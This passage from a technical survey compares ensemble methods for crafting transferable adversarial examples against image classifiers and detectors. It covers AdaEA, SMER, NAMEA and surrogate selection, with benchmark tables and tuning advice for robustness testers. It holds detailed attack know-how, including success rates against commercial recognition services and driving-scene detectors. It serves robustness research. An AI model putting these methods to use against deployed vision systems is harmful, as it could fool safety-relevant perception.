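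The effect of the threshold $\eta$ depends on the number of surrogates. The average cosine among $K$ directions cannot fall below $-1/(K-1)$, because the squared length of their sum cannot be negative. This limit is −1 for two surrogates, −0.33 for four and −0.25 for five. If the surrogates' gradients were unrelated, a filter with $\eta = -0.3$ would remove 35% of the pixels for two surrogates and less than 4% for four. With five or more, it could not remove any. Chen, Yin and colleagues chose −0.3 in a test with two surrogates and then used it with four. The 15-point gain from the filter with four surrogates is therefore surprisingly large. Either the gradients of convolutional networks and transformers oppose each other at many pixels, or the filter used in the experiments differed from the formula.

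BlackboxBench warns that AdaEA's settings depend heavily on the surrogates used, and this calculation gives one reason. A tester who changes the ensemble should retune $\beta$ and $\eta$ on networks other than the target.

### The Common Weakness Attack

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, start from what the attacker wants, a high average loss over all the networks that might be the target. Let $p_k$ be the peak of network $k$'s loss that lies closest to the image $x$. The gradient is zero at a peak, so the second-order approximation of the loss has no linear term:

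$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_k(x)\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[L_k(p_k)\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x-p_k)^\top H_k\,(x-p_k)\big]$$

$H_k$ describes how sharply the loss falls away from the peak. The first term is the average height of the peaks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues leave it alone, citing results that the local optima of neural networks are nearly as good as the best one. The second term is the penalty for missing the peaks. It is at most

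$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|H_k\|_F\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-p_k\|_2^2\big]$$

if the sharpness of a peak is unrelated to its distance from $x$. The two factors are the two parts of a "common weakness". The image should lie where the networks' loss surfaces are flat, and it should lie close to every network's own peak. Halving the curvature halves the penalty, while halving the distances cuts it to a quarter.

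Nobody can measure the distances directly, but the surrogates' gradients $g_k$ at $x$ limit them. Near a peak, $p_k - x$ is approximately $H_k^{-1} g_k$, so the squared distance is at most $C\|g_k\|^2$ for some constant $C$. If the attack has reached a peak of the averaged loss, the gradients sum to zero, and expanding the square of that sum gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \|x-p_k\|_2^2 \;\le\; -\frac{2C}{K}\sum_{j<k} g_j \cdot g_k$$

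Gradient conflict therefore indicates how far apart the surrogates' peaks may be. The bound is meaningful only at such a point, because elsewhere its right-hand side can be negative. The attack still uses the bound as a guide and tries to increase the products $g_j \cdot g_k$ throughout.

Each step has three parts:

1. Move a short distance $r$ against the fused gradient, to a point where the attack is doing worse. Measuring gradients from there favours flat regions, as sharpness-aware minimisation does for a network's weights.
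2. From that point, attack the surrogates one after another. Scale each gradient to length 1, add it to an inner momentum and take a step of size $\beta$.
3. Use the total displacement from $x_t$ as the gradient in an ordinary momentum step.

The second part raises the agreement between gradients without computing any second derivatives. With two surrogates and unscaled gradients, the second gradient comes from a point that the first step has already moved. Averaged over both orders, the total displacement is

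$$\beta\,(g_1 + g_2) + \frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\nabla_x (g_1 \cdot g_2)$$

The first term is the usual ensemble step. The second moves the image towards regions where the two surrogates' gradients agree. Scaling the gradients to length 1 turns their dot product into a cosine and stops a surrogate with large gradients from dominating.

The experiment attacked 31 targets with a budget of 16/255 and 10 steps, using four ordinary ResNets, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained transformer as surrogates. Part 2 alone raised the momentum attack's success against the transformer ViT-B/16 by nearly 30 points, and the full method raised success against adversarially trained ResNets by about 40 points over existing attacks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues explain that part 2 helps most when at least one surrogate resembles the target, because the other surrogates would otherwise outweigh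 it. Part 1 gave a steady gain whether or not any surrogate resembled the target. The large gains on defended targets therefore depend on having defended surrogates in the ensemble.

The attack needs about twice as many gradient evaluations per step as the momentum attack, but it still beat the other attacks on average with half the steps. It has three step sizes to set. The inner one, $\beta = 50$, multiplies a gradient of length 1 that has 150,528 values for a 224-by-224 colour image, so $\beta$ needs resetting for other image sizes or pixel scales.

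### SMER

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*, argue against smoothing out the differences between surrogates, because they think those differences make an ensemble useful against an unfamiliar architecture. They also measured how far each attack's gradients departed from the ensemble average. The departure kept growing over the iterations even for SVRE and AdaEA, which both aim to reduce it. This casts some doubt on the usual explanation of why those two attacks work.

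Their attack, SMER, also runs an inner loop on a trial image, with four inner steps per surrogate in each outer step. Each inner step attacks one surrogate, in a random order that covers all of them before repeating any. SMER has no correction towards the average, so it closely resembles the longitudinal rule with shuffling, run for four rounds before each real step. Random order did about 5 points better than a fixed order.

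SMER also learns a weight $\omega_k$ for each surrogate during the attack. After computing each inner gradient, it uses the loss of the weighted ensemble as a reward $R$ and updates the weights to reduce $-\ln R$. Tang and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning, though the update is an ordinary gradient step.

It is unclear whether the weights help much. When the attack uses one surrogate at a time, $\omega_k$ only multiplies that surrogate's logits, and the attack then normalises the gradient. With two classes, any positive weight would cancel out. With many classes, it only changes which wrong classes the attack favours. The reward also rises if the weights shift towards surrogates that the attack has already fooled. In the published ablation, adding the weights to ordinary logit averaging improves the results, and adding the one-at-a-time steps improves them further, but the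 ablation does not test those steps without the weights.

SMER's results are strong. With a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 10 outer steps, momentum attacks made on four convolutional networks fooled the same three adversarially trained networks 62.1% of the time with SMER, 54.2% with SVRE and 37.0% with AdaEA. AdaEA did worse than equal weights, which is another sign that its settings do not carry over to a different ensemble. With two convolutional and two transformer surrogates, SMER raised the momentum attack's average success from 81.8% to 90.8% on convolutional targets and from 78.5% to 88.4% on transformers. Targeted attacks combined with random resizing and shifting succeeded against the adversarially trained networks 2.3% of the time with logit averaging and 27.3% with SMER.

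Tang and colleagues do not report how much computation SMER needs. With four surrogates, each outer step needs 16 gradients for the image, and each gradient comes with a pass through all four surrogates to compute the reward. The comparison with logit averaging fixes the number of outer steps, so SMER gets far more computation. SMER's main settings are the number of inner steps and the learning rate for the weights.

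### NAMEA

Convolutional networks and transformers often rely on different parts of a picture. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 ImageNet pictures and covered the regions that mattered most to a ResNet-18 with random noise. Accuracy fell by up to 30% for convolutional networks and by less than 10% for transformers. Their attack, NAMEA, therefore also uses the regions that a surrogate does not attend to, because these may matter to a target model of the other type.

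The attack finds these regions with Grad-CAM, a standard method that scores each location by how strongly a late layer's activations there support the true label. Each outer step makes two trial copies of the image and runs 16 inner steps on both, one surrogate at a time:

1. On the first copy, take ordinary attack steps, which mostly follow the regions the surrogates attend to.
2. On the second copy, fill every location that scores at least $\eta = 0.6$ with random noise, then compute the gradient and take a step. The surrogate has to respond to what is left.
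3. Add the two final gradients, first removing from the second one any part that falls inside the attended region.

NAMEA also rescales gradients inside the surrogates during the second pass. It enlarges them in the middle layers of convolutional networks, which other research has found to transfer better, and shrinks them in the weaker channels of transformers. This part is dispensable, since removing it lowered the results by about 2 points.

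Zou and colleagues used the same four surrogates as the AdaEA experiment, a budget of 8/255 and 10 outer steps. These are some of the average success rates, in per cent, on nine transformer-type and eight convolutional ImageNet targets:

| Attack | Transformers, iterative | Convolutional, iterative | Transformers, momentum with random resizing | Convolutional, momentum with random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
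| Equal weighting | 20.3 | 27.6 | 50.0 | 63.5 |
| SMER | 32.6 | 38.7 | 72.1 | 78.5 |
| NAMEA | 46.7 | 51.0 | 77.5 | 83.7 |

Leaving out the second copy lowered average success by 9.2 points, and leaving out the first lowered it by 7.4. To test whether any second copy would work as well, Zou and colleagues also tried using the attended regions or random patches. Both gave clearly lower success than the unattended regions, which supports their explanation.

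On image-recognition services from Google, Alibaba and Baidu, NAMEA's examples succeeded 55%, 53% and 64% of the time, compared with 52%, 48% and 61% for SMER. Each rate comes from 100 images, so the gaps of 3 to 5 points could easily be due to chance.

Success fell on both types of target when $\eta$ was raised or lowered from 0.6. The tester also has to choose which layer of each surrogate Grad-CAM uses to compute its scores. The method cannot make up for an architecture missing from the surrogates. When all the surrogates were convolutional, the plain iterative version fooled the transformers only 13.4% of the time.

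### What the remedies cost

Zou and colleagues also timed the attacks on one graphics card, with four surrogates and momentum with random resizing as the base attack.

| Attack | Seconds per image | GPU memory (GB) | Settings most likely to need retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 0.03 | 4.5 | None |
| Common Weakness Attack | 0.05 | 4.5 | Backward, inner and outer step sizes |
| AdaEA | 0.10 | 22.1 | Weight scale, filter threshold |
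| SVRE | 0.21 | 10.2 | Number and size of inner steps |
| SMER | 0.70 | 6.1 | Number of inner steps, learning rate for the weights |
| NAMEA | 0.91 | 6.5 | Attention threshold, layer for Grad-CAM |

NAMEA takes about 30 times as long as equal weighting, but a test on 1,000 images still takes about 15 minutes. For most testers, retuning time will matter more. Even the remedy that needs the least compute can lower success when the setup changes. In the same study, the Common Weakness Attack without an outer momentum raised success on transformers from 20.3% to 30.5% but lowered it on convolutional networks from 27.6% to 21.3%.

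### Checking for conflict first

To check whether an ensemble has a conflict worth reducing, a tester can compute each surrogate's gradient on about 100 images, once at the clean image and once after a few attack steps. Xiong and colleagues compared surrogates in pairs using the cosine between the signs of their gradients, which suits an attack that steps along the sign. Low cosines are normal for ImageNet networks, so they don't by themselves show a conflict worth reducing.

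The scaling-law study tracked the length of the averaged gradient as it added models. This length is more informative if the tester first scales every gradient to length 1, because otherwise a short average may only mean that some surrogates have small gradients. With four surrogates, a length well above 0.5 means that the gradients share a direction, about 0.5 means they are unrelated, and well below 0.5 means they oppose one another. Late in the attack, a short average may also mean that the fused loss has peaked, so the early measurement is easier to interpret.

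The most useful measurement is probably the cosine between the gradient the attack follows and each surrogate's own gradient. If these cosines are about equal and the attack fools every surrogate, then no surrogate is being overridden by the others, and a method for reducing conflict can do little to help. If one surrogate has a much lower cosine than the rest, as the transformer did in the example above, it has too little influence on the attack. Scaling each surrogate's gradient to the same length before adding them takes almost no extra compute and is worth trying before any of the five attacks.

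The check's two measurements take 800 gradient evaluations with four surrogates and 100 images, while a ten-step SVRE attack on the same images takes 36,000.

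## How many surrogates to use and how different they should be

The attacks in the previous section change how a fixed set of surrogates works together, but a tester can also change the set. If making an adversarial example is like training a model, as Dong and colleagues suggested, then attacking four surrogates is like training on four examples. By this analogy, adding surrogates should help, but adding near-copies should help less than adding different networks.

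### Transferability error

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turned this comparison into a theory. They assume that the target and the surrogates come from the same distribution of classifiers, $P$. An image $x'$ has an average loss over that whole distribution, $L_P$, and an average loss over the $K$ surrogates the attacker holds, $L_E$:

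$$L_P(x') = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P}\big[\ell(f(x'), y)\big], \qquad L_E(x') = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell(f_k(x'), y)$$

The attacker wants a high $L_P$ but can compute only $L_E$. If $x^*$ is the permitted image with the highest $L_P$, the transferability error of $x'$ is

$$\mathrm{TE}(x') = L_P(x^*) - L_P(x')$$

The error is zero for the best possible image. If the attack has found the image with the highest $L_E$, then $L_E(x')$ is at least $L_E(x^*)$, and therefore

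$$\mathrm{TE}(x') \;\le\; \big[L_P(x^*) - L_E(x^*)\big] + \big[L_E(x') - L_P(x')\big]$$

Each bracket compares the surrogates with the whole distribution at one image. If the surrogates represent the distribution well, both brackets are small, and so is the error. Real attacks take a few sign steps and rarely reach the maximum of $L_E$, which adds an error that the theory does not include.

### Vulnerability and diversity

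Yao and colleagues split the loss into two parts. In their simplest case there are two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and each network outputs a number $f_k$ whose sign gives the label. The loss is the squared difference between the output and the true label. With $\bar f$ for the average output,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(f_k - y)^2 = (\bar f - y)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(f_k - \bar f)^2$$

The first term on the right, called vulnerability, is the loss of the average output. The second, called diversity, is the variance of the outputs.

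Suppose the true label is 1 and three surrogates output −0.2, −0.6 and 0.2 for an adversarial example. Their squared losses are 1.44, 2.56 and 0.64, which average 1.547. The average output is −0.2, so the vulnerability is $(-0.2-1)^2 = 1.44$. The diversity is $(0 + 0.16 + 0.16)/3 = 0.107$. Vulnerability and diversity add up to the average loss of 1.547.

The same decomposition holds for the whole distribution of classifiers, so both terms reduce the transferability error. Yao and colleagues conclude that an attacker should choose strong and diverse surrogates.

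A higher loss that comes from disagreement need not mean that more networks are fooled. In the example above, the third network still labels the image correctly. If all three networks output −0.2 instead, the average loss would fall to 1.44, yet all three would mislabel the image. The diversity in the transferability error is also the spread of outputs over all the networks that might be the target, so the choice of surrogates affects it only indirectly, through the image they produce. The split is therefore more useful for explaining the loss than for choosing surrogates.

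The two terms also trade off, much like bias and variance in statistics. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and average $\bar f$, their variance is at most $1 - \bar f^2$. Diversity reaches its maximum of 1 only if half the networks output 1 and half output −1, which makes vulnerability 1 as well. Vulnerability reaches its maximum of 4 only if the attack succeeds completely against every network, so that all of them output −1 and diversity is 0.

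Yao and colleagues use this trade-off to explain why some attacks, such as SVRE and AdaEA, reduce the differences between surrogates while others, such as SMER, preserve them. In their view, the first group gives up diversity to gain vulnerability. The explanation is loose because the theory is about differences between the surrogates' outputs, not the differences between gradients that these attacks reduce or preserve. Two ImageNet networks can give the same label with the same confidence and still have nearly perpendicular gradients.

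### The complexity bound

The theory's more practical result is an upper limit on the transferability error. It uses a quantity called the ensemble's Rademacher complexity:

$$R_K = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\Big[\sup_{x'} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k\,\ell(f_k(x'), y)\Big]$$

Each $\sigma_k$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. For each assignment of signs, the formula selects the image that best combines high loss on the networks marked $+1$ with low loss on those marked $-1$. A high $R_K$ means that, for almost any subset of the surrogates, some perturbation fools that subset but not the rest, just as Nakkiran's perturbations fooled one ResNet-18 but not ten others. An attack can then easily overfit.

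In one version of the bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{TE} \;\le\; 4R_K + 6\beta\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\ln\frac{4\sqrt{2H}}{\delta}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the largest possible loss, and $H$ measures how much the surrogates' weights depend on one another. $H$ is 1 if they are independent and larger otherwise. For fully connected networks with $l$ layers, Yao and colleagues also show that

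$$R_K \le \frac{\big(\sqrt{(2\ln 2)\,l}+1\big)\,B\,W}{\sqrt{K}}$$

where $B$ is the greatest length of an input and $W$ multiplies together the largest weight norm in each layer. The bound therefore tightens with more surrogates, with surrogates that depend less on one another, and with simpler surrogates, meaning those with smaller weights.

The bound is a very weak numerical guarantee. For a loss between 0 and 1, fully independent surrogates, $\delta = 0.05$ and a complexity of zero, it is 6.5 with four surrogates and 1.6 with 64, although the error can never exceed 1. It first falls below 1 at 171 surrogates. Like the lower bound on transfer for a single surrogate, it is useful mainly for identifying which quantities matter.

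The evidence for simpler surrogates is mixed. Yao and colleagues capped the size of the surrogates' weights and measured average accuracy under attack, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Accuracy was 92.1% with the tightest cap, 77.9% with a moderate one and 80.5% with the loosest, so making the surrogates too simple weakened the attack far more than leaving them too complex. Attacks from the convolutional surrogates left accuracy above 95% at every setting. On ImageNet, the team fine-tuned three surrogates with a loss that shrank their weights. This raised the momentum attack's success by 0.7 to 2.9 points on the four targets with the most room for improvement among those whose architectures were not in the ensemble. Fine-tuning changes more than weight size, so this small gain may have another cause.

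### The test on 54 models

To test the theory, Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on each of several datasets, including MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They trained one network for each combination of six architectures (three fully connected and three convolutional), three kinds of data transformation and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They trained the target, a ResNet-18, separately.

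They ran the momentum attack for 20 steps and found that the success rate and the loss rose together. The variance of the outputs was about a tenth of the loss and had no consistent trend. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST it rose and then fell. On CIFAR-10 it rose throughout for fully connected surrogates, but for convolutional ones its direction depended on the weight decay.

Using more surrogates in a single attack, up to 18, increased success on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 the diversity term sometimes fell as the ensemble grew, but it was about 100 times smaller than the vulnerability term.

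These results support using more surrogates, but they give little support to diversity as the theory defines it, because diversity in that sense contributed almost nothing to the loss. The experiments also cannot separate the effect of the number of surrogates from the effect of their variety, because the ensembles started with fully connected networks and added convolutional ones later. The larger ensembles therefore also contained networks more like the convolutional target.

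### The logarithmic scaling law

Liu and colleagues, whose scaling-law study measured gradient conflict in large ensembles, tested much larger ensembles of full-size ImageNet classifiers. They collected 64 public networks, from AlexNet to vision transformers, and used random subsets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64 as surrogates. The seven targets included Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt networks. The targeted attacks used 100 photographs, five chosen classes (cat, car, ship, deer and bird), a budget of 8/255 and 40 steps. They combined the Common Weakness Attack with random changes to the image's frequency content.

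Success grew roughly in a straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of the ensemble size:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = a \log_2 K + b$$

The slope $a$ is the number of points each doubling adds. For a given chosen class, it depended on the target's architecture. The intercept $b$ also varied with the chosen class and the settings.

The success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, so each doubling adds the same gain but takes more computation than the last. At 40 steps, going from one surrogate to two takes 40 more gradient evaluations per image, while going from 32 to 64 takes 1,280 more, before counting the extra copies for the frequency changes. Equal gains therefore require exponentially more surrogates, which is less encouraging than Liu and colleagues' description of the success rate as converging exponentially.

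The reported improvement from scaling on ordinary classifiers is over 30%, but the baseline isn't stated. If this means 30 percentage points over the six doublings from one surrogate to 64, each doubling adds about 5 points, which is about the size of the noise. The mean squared errors of the fitted lines, between 0.0023 and 0.0040, correspond to typical misses of 5 to 6 points. With 100 images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points from the choice of images alone.

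The law's line has to flatten eventually because success cannot exceed 100%. In untargeted attacks this happens so soon that Liu and colleagues had to cut the budget to 2/255 to see a straight line. The line appeared only with attacks that reduce gradient conflict, not with the plain momentum attack.

Liu and colleagues conclude that researchers should focus on larger ensembles instead of intricate algorithms, but their own comparison of attacks weakens that advice. Adding the frequency changes to the Common Weakness Attack raised success by 6 to 26 points across three targets and two chosen classes. At 5 points per doubling, the ensemble size would have to double about one to five times to match that gain.

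### Why the theorem does not cover the data

The scaling-law study also proves a convergence result for surrogates drawn independently at random from a distribution of classifiers. If the attack finds the best image for each ensemble of $K$ surrogates, that image approaches the ideal one at a rate of $1/\sqrt{K}$, and its excess loss shrinks as $1/K$. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the excess averages $D/(2K)$, where $D$ is the number of pixel values.

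Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their 64 networks are not independent draws, since they are public models pretrained on ImageNet. Many also belong to the same architecture families, including eight RegNets, seven VGGs and six EfficientNets, so they provide less variety than 64 independent networks would. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as a sign that attacks converge and do not link it directly to the measured line.

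The theorem also concerns the loss, and a loss that shrinks as $1/K$ does not imply a success rate that grows with $\log K$. The proof sets the gradient to zero at the best image, which is correct if that image lies inside the ε-ball but generally not if it lies on the edge, where attacks often finish. The formula is also being applied far outside the range where it is valid. For a 224-by-224 colour image and 64 surrogates, it predicts an excess loss of about 1,176, while the measured losses were between 0 and about 10. The logarithmic law is an empirical pattern, and it may not hold far beyond 64 surrogates.

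### Results from four surrogates

Liu and colleagues found that the success of small ensembles varied greatly with the networks in them. Most papers on fusion use a single set of about four networks, so their success rates depend partly on that choice.

The experiments in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* indicate the size of the effect. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for one attack (momentum with logit averaging, 16/255, ten steps) with six sets of four surrogates. The last column is for an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2.

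| Four surrogates | ViT-B | Swin-B | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set modelled on earlier papers | 29.9 | 33.9 | 27.7 |
| Four VGGs | 45.4 | 43.8 | 50.9 |
| Four ResNets | 51.2 | 51.3 | 63.5 |
| Four DPNs | 55.0 | 54.8 | 73.3 |
| Four DenseNets | 58.3 | 56.3 | 71.0 |
| One from each of these families | 59.2 | 60.4 | 75.8 |

The best set of surrogates has twice the success rate of the worst on ViT-B and nearly three times its success rate on the defended network. These differences are larger than most gains that papers report for new fusion methods.

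Comparing two methods on the same four surrogates is fair, but the ranking may change with another four. For example, AdaEA beat equal weighting in the AdaEA paper's experiments but lost to it in the SMER paper's. A tester with a small ensemble should repeat the attack on several randomly chosen sets of surrogates and report the spread of the results.

### A large pool at the cost of a small one

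An attack can use only some of its surrogates at each step. The Selective Ensemble Attack, introduced in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, draws a few networks at random from a large pool at each step, averages their logits and takes a momentum step. Over the whole attack, each image is optimized against most of the pool, but each step needs only as much computation as a small ensemble. With one network per step, the method would be a random version of the longitudinal rule.

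If the pool has $s$ networks and the attack draws $m$ at each of $T$ steps, the expected number of different networks it uses is

$$s\left(1 - \Big(1 - \frac{m}{s}\Big)^{T}\right)$$

An attack that randomly picks four of 20 networks at each of ten steps uses about 18 different networks on average. It takes 40 gradient evaluations per image, compared with 200 for attacking all 20 networks at every step.

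The main test used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and eight targets (two convolutional networks, two transformers and four defences). With the same four surrogates at every step, the momentum attack succeeded 72.6% of the time on average. The selective attack, which draws four surrogates from a pool of 20 at each step, raised this to 88.4%, and attacking all 20 at every step gave 93.2%. The selective attack achieved about three-quarters of the gain from using all 20, with no more gradient evaluations than the fixed four. Averaged over eight base attacks, it beat the fixed four by 8.5 points, with a smaller lead for stronger base attacks, which had less room to improve.

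The table compares it with the methods for reducing gradient conflict, which attacked the same four networks throughout. Success is averaged over the eight targets, and time is the total for all 1,000 images.

| Attack | Success (%) | Minutes | GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective, four of 20 per step | 88.4 | 5.9 | 14.1 |
| SMER | 80.4 | 92.9 | 21.9 |
| SVRE | 79.8 | 36.8 | 15.5 |
| AdaEA | 73.8 | 88.7 | 19.1 |
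| Common Weakness Attack | 73.2 | 9.1 | 20.1 |

The selective attack had access to 20 networks and the others to four, so the table shows the value of a larger pool more than the merits of any fusion method. The approaches can also be combined. In a test with a pool of four, drawing three networks at each step raised the Common Weakness Attack's average success rate by 6 points compared with using the same three throughout.

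With two networks per step, learning which networks to pick did not beat drawing them at random. Attacks succeeded 83.0% of the time with the learned choice and 83.5% with independent random draws. The best result, 85.5%, came from random draws that did not repeat a network until the attack had used all 20.

Storing the 20 networks also took up about a fifth of the memory of a 24 GB graphics card. Loading them from disk as needed instead added roughly two minutes to a run with four networks per step. Even with loading time included, drawing two of the 20 networks gave 82.4% in 5.3 minutes, against 72.7% in 5.4 minutes for a fixed set of four.

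These results agree with *Bag of Tricks* when the pool is fixed. *Bag of Tricks* found that using every surrogate at each step was at least as good as using a random subset, and attacking all 20 networks at once was also best here. A subset does better only when the amount of computation is fixed and the alternative is a smaller pool.

When the pool grew from four to 40 networks, with four used per step, the success rate rose quickly until the pool reached about 20 and more slowly after that. The logarithmic law predicts some of this slowdown, because growing from four to 20 is more than two doublings and from 20 to 40 is only one. The success rate was also approaching 100%. In addition, ten steps with four networks each can use at most 40 different networks, and because of repeated draws they use only 26 of a pool of 40 on average. A tester with a larger pool should run more steps or draw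 without repeats.

### Choosing surrogates for their differences

In the table of six ensembles, mixing families seems to help, but only a little. The mixed set beat the best single family by 0.9 points on ViT-B, 4.1 on Swin-B and 2.5 on the defended network. All the models in the mixed set were convolutional, though, so they differed only within one broad type.

*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* also tested surrogates that differed more in architecture. The experiment started with three convolutional surrogates, added a fourth network and drew three of the four at each step. On the transformer DeiT-B, attacks using the original three succeeded 58.8% of the time. Adding another convolutional network raised this to 63.7% (ResNet-50) or 66.9% (DenseNet-201), while adding a transformer raised it to 84.4% (ViT-B) or 93.8% (CaiT-S). On a convolutional target, DPN-131, the four additions raised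 success from 94.7% to between 95.9% and 97.5%. Because adding a network of the target's general type helped far more than adding another of a type already present, a tester who does not know the target's architecture should include at least one surrogate of each plausible type.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, choose surrogates by how much their gradients differ. Their networks are object detectors, which locate objects in an image as well as naming them. For each pair of networks, they compute the average cosine between the two networks' gradients on a sample of images, and they start with the pair that has the lowest average. They then repeatedly add the network whose highest average cosine with any network already chosen is lowest, until the ensemble is large enough.

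For example, suppose four networks have these cosines:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.30 | | |
| C | 0.10 | 0.12 | |
| D | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The rule starts with A and D. It adds C next because C's highest cosine similarity with either is 0.15, compared with 0.30 for B. B is less similar to D than C is, but it is too similar to A to be chosen next.

The rule selected YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet, a mixture of convolutional networks and transformers. In simulated driving scenes, the resulting attack lowered confidence below 50% in 82.1% of cases for unseen convolutional detectors and 80.0% for unseen transformers. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, which are closely related, worked much worse together as surrogates than pairs of less similar networks. Transfer improved as the ensemble grew from two surrogates to four, but adding a fifth, RTMDet, helped very little. Liu,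 Wang and colleagues explain that the first four already covered its gradients.

The fifth surrogate's small effect is consistent with the scaling law, under which going from four surrogates to five is only a third of a doubling. The effect also depends on which network was added. The numbers come from detectors with their own loss functions and a separate procedure for aligning gradients, so they may not carry over to classifiers.

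Another weakness of the greedy rule is that it starts with the two least similar networks, and a network whose gradients are unlike those of the whole pool is likely to be unlike the target as well. When Liu, Wang and colleagues used a single surrogate, Swin-T transferred better to convolutional detectors than YOLOv3 did. They attribute this to Swin-T's gradients being closer to those of the other convolutional networks in the pool. The best single surrogate is therefore a network typical of the pool.

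For classifiers, choosing surrogates by dissimilarity could favour bad ones. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with CutMix or label smoothing had unusually low gradient similarity to ordinary networks, and their adversarial examples transferred poorly. The rule would tend to pick these networks first. Before applying it, a tester should make adversarial examples on each candidate separately and drop any network whose examples rarely fool the rest of the pool.

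## Measuring success and comparing tuning with fusion

A tester with limited time needs to know whether to tune one surrogate or fuse the outputs of several. Papers that introduce a tuning method usually compare it with other tuning methods, and papers on fusion mostly compare fusion attacks. Comparing the two approaches therefore requires benchmarks that run many kinds of attack under the same settings.

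### What an average success rate contains

Wang and colleagues tested every attack in their TransferAttack benchmark on the same 13 models and 1,000 images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The models are four convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defences. Most tuned attacks used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and the fusion attacks used all four convolutional networks as surrogates. The published averages cover all 13 models, including the surrogates.

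Including the surrogates in the average success rate inflates it more for fusion than for tuning. The published average for attacking the four networks with equal weights is 66.8%, but 30.7 of those points come from the surrogates, which the attack fools at least 99.4% of the time. With a tuned ResNet-50, the surrogate can add at most 7.7 points. The defences' errors on clean images also distort the average.

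The four transformers are a better test because none of the attacks in the table below used one as a surrogate. The plain iterative attack averages only 12.3% on them, so errors on clean images probably account for no more than that. The table gives success rates in per cent, and its last column is the average over these four models, recomputed from the benchmark's results.

| Attack | Surrogates | All 13 models | Four transformers |
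|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, no tuning | ResNet-50 | 38.3 | 22.8 |
| Linear Backpropagation | ResNet-50 | 46.6 | 30.7 |
| Skip Gradient Method | ResNet-50 | 46.5 | 33.9 |
| Backward Propagation Attack | ResNet-50 | 66.5 | 58.0 |
| Model Alignment | ResNet-50 | 66.1 | 59.2 |
| Adversarial Weight Tuning | ResNet-50 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| Distribution Relevant Attack | ResNet-50 | 86.4 | 82.0 |
| Ghost Networks | See below | 43.9 | 24.7 |
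| LGV | See below | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Bayesian attack | See below | 74.1 | 71.0 |
| Equal-weight fusion | Four convolutional | 66.8 | 54.4 |
| SVRE | Four convolutional | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| AdaEA | Four convolutional | 67.1 | 54.1 |
| SMER | Four convolutional | 65.3 | 55.3 |
| Common Weakness Attack | Four convolutional | 59.7 | 39.7 |

Fusing four networks more than doubles the momentum attack's success on the transformers. The older tuning methods, which change only the backward pass, raise it much less. The Backward Propagation Attack also changes only the backward pass but slightly beats fusion. The two strongest methods change the surrogate's weights. Model Alignment is marginally worse than equal-weight fusion when averaged over all 13 models, but 4.8 points better when averaged over the transformers.

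### Adaptive weighting in the same table

Wang and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that equal weighting is suboptimal and that SVRE, AdaEA, the Common Weakness Attack and SMER outperform it. Only AdaEA has a higher published average than equal weighting, by 0.3 points, and that lead comes from its results against two defences that clean the image before classifying it. On the transformers, only SMER beats equal weighting, by 0.9 points.

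In a test on 1,000 images, the choice of images gives a success rate near 54% a standard error of about 1.6 points. The attacks share the same images, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a lead of less than a point could still easily disappear on another set. Larger gaps are more reliable. In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues repeated their evaluation on five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

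The Common Weakness Attack is 14.7 points behind equal weights, far more than noise can explain. It fools three of its surrogates at least 99.9% of the time but ResNet-50 only 87.1%, so it probably gives ResNet-50 too little influence. The gap may be due more to the attack's step sizes than to the method itself.

### One surrogate or four?

The benchmark lists Ghost Networks, LGV and the Bayesian attack as ensemble attacks that use the same four convolutional surrogates, but the success rates suggest that these attacks did not optimise against all four. An attack that did should fool all four almost every time, as equal-weight fusion does. Ghost Networks fooled ResNet-50 99.3% of the time but Inception-v3 only 51.6%. LGV's rates were 91.4% and 80.6%.

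The untargeted results are less clear for the Bayesian attack, which fooled all four networks at least 96.5% of the time. But in the targeted test, it succeeded 97.1% of the time on ResNet-50 and 39.4% on Inception-v3, where equal-weight fusion reached 98.9%. All three methods therefore look like attacks on a single ResNet-50, the surrogate that the LGV and Bayesian papers also used on ImageNet. If so, they belong with the tuning methods, and the Bayesian attack's 71.0% is a result for one tuned network.

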